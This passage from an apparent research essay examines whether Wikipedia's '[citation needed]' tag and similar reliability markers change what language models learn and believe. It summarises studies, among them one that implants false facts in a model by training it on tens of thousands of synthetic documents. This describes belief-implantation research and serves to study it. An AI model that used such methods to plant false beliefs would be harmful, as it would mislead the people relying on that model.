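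The banner could be appropriate, since a machine-written biography may well need better sources. One could check by comparing many such drafts to see whether those with the banner have weaker references than those without it. If there's no difference, the models are probably adding it as decoration.

### The tag as an instruction

A person who sets up an AI agent to write reports can tell it to use the tag. Suppose the instructions include this line:

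```
If you cannot verify a source for a claim, write [CITATION NEEDED] after it.
```

An agent that follows an instruction to mark unsourced claims with "[citation needed]" will produce tags that look very much like an editor's. They follow specific claims, indicate a missing source, and disappear when somebody finds one. The agent could pass most of the tests above, but because the instruction supplies the rule, passing wouldn't show that the model had learned the norm from Wikipedia during pretraining.

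A researcher could measure what pretraining adds by giving one group of agents the original instruction and another group the same instruction with `[citation needed]` replaced by a meaningless marker such as `[QX7]`. If both groups mark the same claims, the familiar words contribute nothing. If the first group does better, especially when the instruction doesn't explain the marker and only says to use it "where appropriate", the model must have learned something about the tag in pretraining.

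An agent instructed to add "[citation needed]" also uses the tag slightly differently from a Wikipedia editor. An editor usually puts it on somebody else's claim in an article that people are already reading, while the agent puts it on its own claim in a draft that somebody is supposed to finish. This suits the norm better than a tag in a finished article would, because the sentence isn't yet being offered to readers.

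Honest use of "[citation needed]" depends on the agent having looked for a source. A model without a search tool can only guess which claims would fail verification. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* attributes all the invented references in its audit to the explicit request to cite. Letting the model answer such a request with a placeholder might reduce the number of inventions, though the audit's conclusions don't report a test of that. To check an agent's honesty, a researcher could give it documents that support half the claims in a report, then count separately how often it tags a supported claim and how often it gives a reference for an unsupported one.

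Some of these placeholders will probably reach the web, because people publish unfinished drafts. C4's deletion rule matches only lower-case letters, so it would leave "[CITATION NEEDED]" in the middle of a paragraph untouched. A later model could then learn the tag from business reports and student essays that no Wikipedia editor had tagged.

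## Whether a warning beside a claim changes what a model believes

A person who reads "Humphrey Bogart was an avid snooker player.[citation needed]" will probably trust the claim a little less because of the tag. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether language models do the same. Ando and Harada asked models which sentences need a citation, but a model can identify those sentences correctly and still treat them all as true.

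Experiments with other kinds of warnings and markers give some idea of what to expect. In them, a model "believes" a claim if it answers and acts as if the claim were true. A warning in training text can change what the model learns from the claim, but it won't be in the prompt when the model later answers a question. If the warning is in the prompt, the model reads it together with the claim just before answering.

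### Markers that predict whether a statement is right

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn that a marker goes with unreliable statements, and then learn less from new statements that have it. They used the 2.8-billion-parameter base model Pythia and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias and wrote definitions linking the two. Each definition began with one of two markers, both random six-character strings so that neither meant anything to the model beforehand.

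1. In the first stage, they trained the model on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the good marker always fitted the answers, and definitions with the bad marker never did.
2. In the second stage, they trained it on definitions of new aliases, some with each marker. There were no questions this time, so the marker was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable.
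3. They then asked the model about the new aliases. The correct answers fitted the definitions, whichever marker they had.

The table follows their own example, with made-up markers.

| | Good marker | Bad marker |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, first stage | `tovqex` xyz Cleopatra | `mirdap` abc Socrates |
| Answers, first stage | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Definition, second stage | `tovqex` bgn Darwin | `mirdap` qwe Curie |
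| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

The model did better on the people whose definitions had the good marker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They describe the differences as "small but significant", based on 20 runs with different random strings. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The gap was first noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

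However, on the direct question about names, the model did even better with a third marker it had never seen than with the good marker. The researchers couldn't explain why. When they combined the two stages, the good marker beat the new one. In the direct test, the model seems to have learned to discount the bad marker but not to give the good one extra weight.

The results also depended heavily on how reliable the markers were. When each marker was right only half the time, it had no effect on the model. At 95 percent, the marker outweighed the evidence, so the model absorbed wrong definitions with the good marker more than right definitions with the bad one. "[citation needed]" is probably much closer to the unreliable end, since many of the claims it follows are true.

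The researchers also looked for a mechanism. Each training example produces a *gradient*, which is the direction in which it would change the model's weights. They compared the gradient $g_d$ from a definition with the gradient $g_q$ from a matching question, using cosine similarity:

$$\rho = \frac{g_d \cdot g_q}{\|g_d\|\,\|g_q\|}$$

After the first stage, the two gradients were more alike for new definitions with the good marker, so learning such a definition would do more to help the model answer the question. When the researchers examined the model's internal activations as it answered, they couldn't tell which marker a definition had carried. This suggests that the marker affects how well the model learns a statement, and that the model doesn't look up the marker later.

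### A tag that comes after the claim

Wikipedia's tag has a further disadvantage, which is that it comes after the sentence. A language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it, and training reduces the total

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A language model is trained to predict each token from the text before it, so a tag that follows a claim isn't used in predicting the claim's own tokens. Training on those tokens pushes the model towards "Humphrey Bogart was an avid snooker player" equally hard whether or not an editor has objected. The model also learns to predict the tag, which can affect its predictions of the text that follows. A marker in front of the claim has a much more direct effect, because it is part of the text used to predict the claim.

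Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. They tried every order of marker, alias and name. When the marker came last, as it does on Wikipedia, it had no effect on the direct question about names and a weaker effect than usual on the ordinary questions. A cleanup banner such as `{{Unreferenced}}` is better placed because it appears above the text it applies to, but many converters and extractors drop it.

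### Documents labelled false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that a plain statement at the top of a document that its contents are false often has very little effect on what a model believes, even though such a warning should be far more effective than "[citation needed]".

Researchers wanted to make a model believe false facts. For each one, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an existing chat model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages from C4. In one variation, they began every synthetic document with a notice that somebody had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. In another, they added a longer notice identifying the false parts.

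The notices weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods, such as the idea that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. A more conspicuous notice, describing the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help either. But the models easily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. Either the models don't use this ability during training, or they use it and come to believe the claim anyway.

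One approach that did work was to replace the documents with chats that each began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the facts. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Giving the same instruction in documents was less effective.

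Random strings changed what Pythia learned, while clear English notices had little effect on a much larger model. One likely reason is that Pythia's first stage included answers that contradicted the definitions with the bad marker, which gave the model evidence that the marker mattered. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents all supported the same claim, and the model probably knew little that contradicted the one about Roman concrete. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a version without the first stage, using "is" and "is not" as markers. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on who an alias was, but not when tested on facts such as the person's country. Understanding the words of a warning may therefore have only a limited effect on what a model learns.

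Slocum and colleagues' experiment differs from pretraining on Wikipedia in two ways. Few tagged claims are repeated in 40,000 documents, and they trained a finished chat model rather than a base model. A model might discount a rare claim more easily. But the notices were at the top of the page and explicitly labeled the text false, so there is little reason to expect a vague tag after the sentence to work better.

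Developers can teach a model how much weight to give a label if they use enough examples. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about false facts, each preceded by a "facts" label containing the fact. They then put a new false fact in the label and asked simple questions. The original model treated the new fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9 percent of answers. That rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The trained model abandoned the new fact more readily when challenged than a model trained on documents about that one fact.

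The label in this experiment endorses the claim, which is the reverse of Wikipedia's case. The experiment also depends on thousands of examples that follow the same rule. Sutradhar and Roger included some true facts to keep the model from learning to treat the label as a sign of falsehood, which they evidently thought was possible.

A model can also learn to use markers of doubt in its own writing. SYNTH, a synthetic training set described in *It's All Training* (2026), includes reasoning with symbols for confident and uncertain claims. In models with at least 350 million parameters, answers were less accurate when most of the symbols in the reasoning marked uncertainty, so the symbols were useful to a reader. In the smallest model, which has 56 million parameters, accuracy was the same either way. SYNTH's symbols were designed into the training set, but Wikipedia's tags depend on whether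 an editor happened to notice a sentence.

### Web addresses as markers

A page's web address is a more practical marker because it comes before the text and takes no extra work to collect. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's source address in front of it during pretraining, so a Wikipedia article might start with "en.wikipedia.org". They removed the addresses near the end so the model would also work without them. The method made pretraining up to 33 percent faster. Putting a suitable address in the prompt further improved the model's results and helped reduce harmful output.

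The researchers don't know how the addresses help. A model could learn that encyclopedias are more reliable than gossip sites, or only that they have a different style and different topics. Either way, an address can't replace the tag, because every sentence in an article has the same address. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses Learn2Discern, a benchmark that uses reliability ratings for news sites, and mentions the same limit, which is that a generally reliable site can still publish a doubtful claim.

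Training with labels can also make a model worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, whose rules the researchers could fully control. With short prompts, models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties than models trained without them. With longer prompts, they did about equally well. If this carries over to maintenance tags, a model that learned to rely on them might become worse at noticing doubtful claims that no editor had tagged.

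### Warnings in a prompt

A warning in a prompt avoids the problem of order, because the model reads the whole prompt before it starts to answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how well such warnings work. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that might come from a professor, a friend or a dog, and sampled hundreds of answers to each question. One model wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

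They measured the effect as a change in the *log-odds* of the suggested answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of all other answers. The table converts each average change into the new probability of the suggested answer, assuming the model would have chosen it half the time without a hint.

| Sentence added to the question | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|
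| A dog thinks this is the answer | 88% or more | 88% or more |
| A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time chose this answer | 94% | 83% |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead you thinks this is the answer | 61% | 61% |
| A professor thinks this is not the answer | 4% | 18% |

The predictor's choice should have made no difference, since guessing among four options is also right 25 percent of the time. If a predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, the log-odds should change by

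$$\Delta = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero at 25 percent and negative below that. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0 percent.

In the test most like a tagged web page, Guo and colleagues put the hint inside a retrieved passage and added an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the hint's effect by about 1 to 2 log-odds units, but the effect stayed well above zero. Small models therefore respond strongly to a denial but only partly to a warning about the source. "[citation needed]" is milder than either, so it may have very little effect on these models. Larger models could behave differently, but the researchers didn't have the computing power to run the same test on them.

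Models also seem to take little account of whether a claim has references at all. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and found web pages that supported each answer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of these contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. For a "yes" paragraph $p$ and a question $q$, it is

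$$\text{WR}(p,q) = \frac{1}{|N_q|}\sum_{n \in N_q} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,n,q)=\text{yes}\big]$$

where $N_q$ is the set of "no" paragraphs and $f$ is the model's answer. They tested both orders of the paragraphs and told the models to use only the text provided.

They then edited the "yes" paragraphs. Changes in style, such as adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, mostly had no effect or reduced the win rate, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" Starting the paragraph with a sentence that named the question raised the win rate substantially. If adding references doesn't make a paragraph more convincing, a tag that marks a missing reference may not make it less convincing. However, the models tested, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

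Newer results are mixed. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given conflicting facts clearly preferred more reputable sources. But no model in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently trusted the right source. Llama models favoured whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's confidence didn't properly reflect how unreliable the evidence was, even when the evidence influenced its answer.

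*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models and found that all of them denied true claims more often when the claims came with an invented citation, by about 3 to 22 percentage points. With false claims, citations made some models more likely to accept them and others less likely. So we can't assume that a footnote raises a model's belief in a claim or that a missing-source tag lowers it.

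A model can understand a warning without using it. Learn2Discern tests whether a model misjudges a source's reliability or judges it correctly but doesn't act on that judgement. Slocum and colleagues found something like the second problem in training. Wan and colleagues found that models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little connection with whether it swayed their answers. Asking a model to explain "[citation needed]" would therefore reveal little about how the tag affects its answers.

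### Contradictions that editors marked

*WikiContradict* (2024) comes closer to Wikipedia's own practice because it starts from contradictions that Wikipedia editors had identified. It contains 253 cases, each with the conflicting passages and at least one question that depends on the conflict. The models received several prompts, with different instructions and different parts of the conflicting information, and often failed to recognise or deal with the contradiction.

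The benchmark tests whether a model can do the editor's job, but its conclusions don't address whether the editor's tag would help. Researchers could test this by adding the original tag to half the prompts. The result might not apply to "[citation needed]", because a contradiction tag marks a problem that a reader can check on the page, while a claim without a source may be accurate.

### How much a tag should lower belief

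A model that hardly reacts to "[citation needed]" may be right. Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable discount:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{tag})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{tag})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{tag}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{tag}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose that 95 percent of unsourced claims are true and that editors tag false claims at twice the rate of true ones. A tag then lowers the odds that a claim is true from 19:1 to 9.5:1, or from 95 percent to about 90 percent.

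These numbers are invented, and the real discount could be smaller. If editors reliably deleted nonsense and used the separate tag for dubious claims, the claims that kept "[citation needed]" could be at least as accurate as other unsourced claims. Redi and colleagues suspected that many more statements needed the tag than had it, so a missing tag is only weak evidence that a claim is reliable.

Researchers would need to check roughly 500 tagged claims and 500 untagged claims, all without a source, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap in how often the claims in each group are true. Without such a measurement, we can say whether a model responds to the tag, but not whether it responds too much or too little.

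### Keeping or removing the tags

The best reason to keep the tags in training text is that deleting them, as C4's rule does, loses information. The experiments with markers show that a model can learn to discount statements, and a model trained without the tags cannot learn this from them. Keeping the tags also adds almost nothing to the length of the text.

But a developer who leaves the tags where they are probably won't get much benefit. The tags come after the claim, don't reliably indicate whether it's true, and are often out of date on mirrors. The model may still learn to write them in its output without any improvement in what it believes.

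Deleting the tagged sentence along with the tag avoids both problems. It would remove little text, since probably only about 0.2 percent of sentences have a tag. But if 90 percent of tagged claims are true, the developer would delete about nine true statements for every false one. That might be worthwhile for medical doses, where an error could hurt someone, but not for Bogart's hobbies.

A better compromise is to move the tag from the text to a separate data field, as Barham and colleagues do in MegaWika 2. Developers could then put a marker before each doubted sentence, where the evidence suggests it would have more effect, and remove the markers near the end of training, as researchers have done with web addresses.

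To test this, a researcher could add invented facts to ordinary articles and train three copies of a model with at least 1 billion parameters. One copy would see the facts without a tag, one would see them followed by "[citation needed]", and one would see them with a marker in front. The researcher would then ask each copy about the facts without showing any tags. A fourth copy, trained on text that directly denies the facts, would show how large the effect could be.

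The marker would still need to predict something. Wikipedia's page histories could help, because they show what eventually happened to many tagged claims. Editors added sources to some and deleted others. Deletion doesn't prove that a claim was false, and some editors remove whatever has been tagged for a long time. But a developer could use these outcomes to give different markers to the kinds of claims that usually gained a source and the kinds that usually were deleted.
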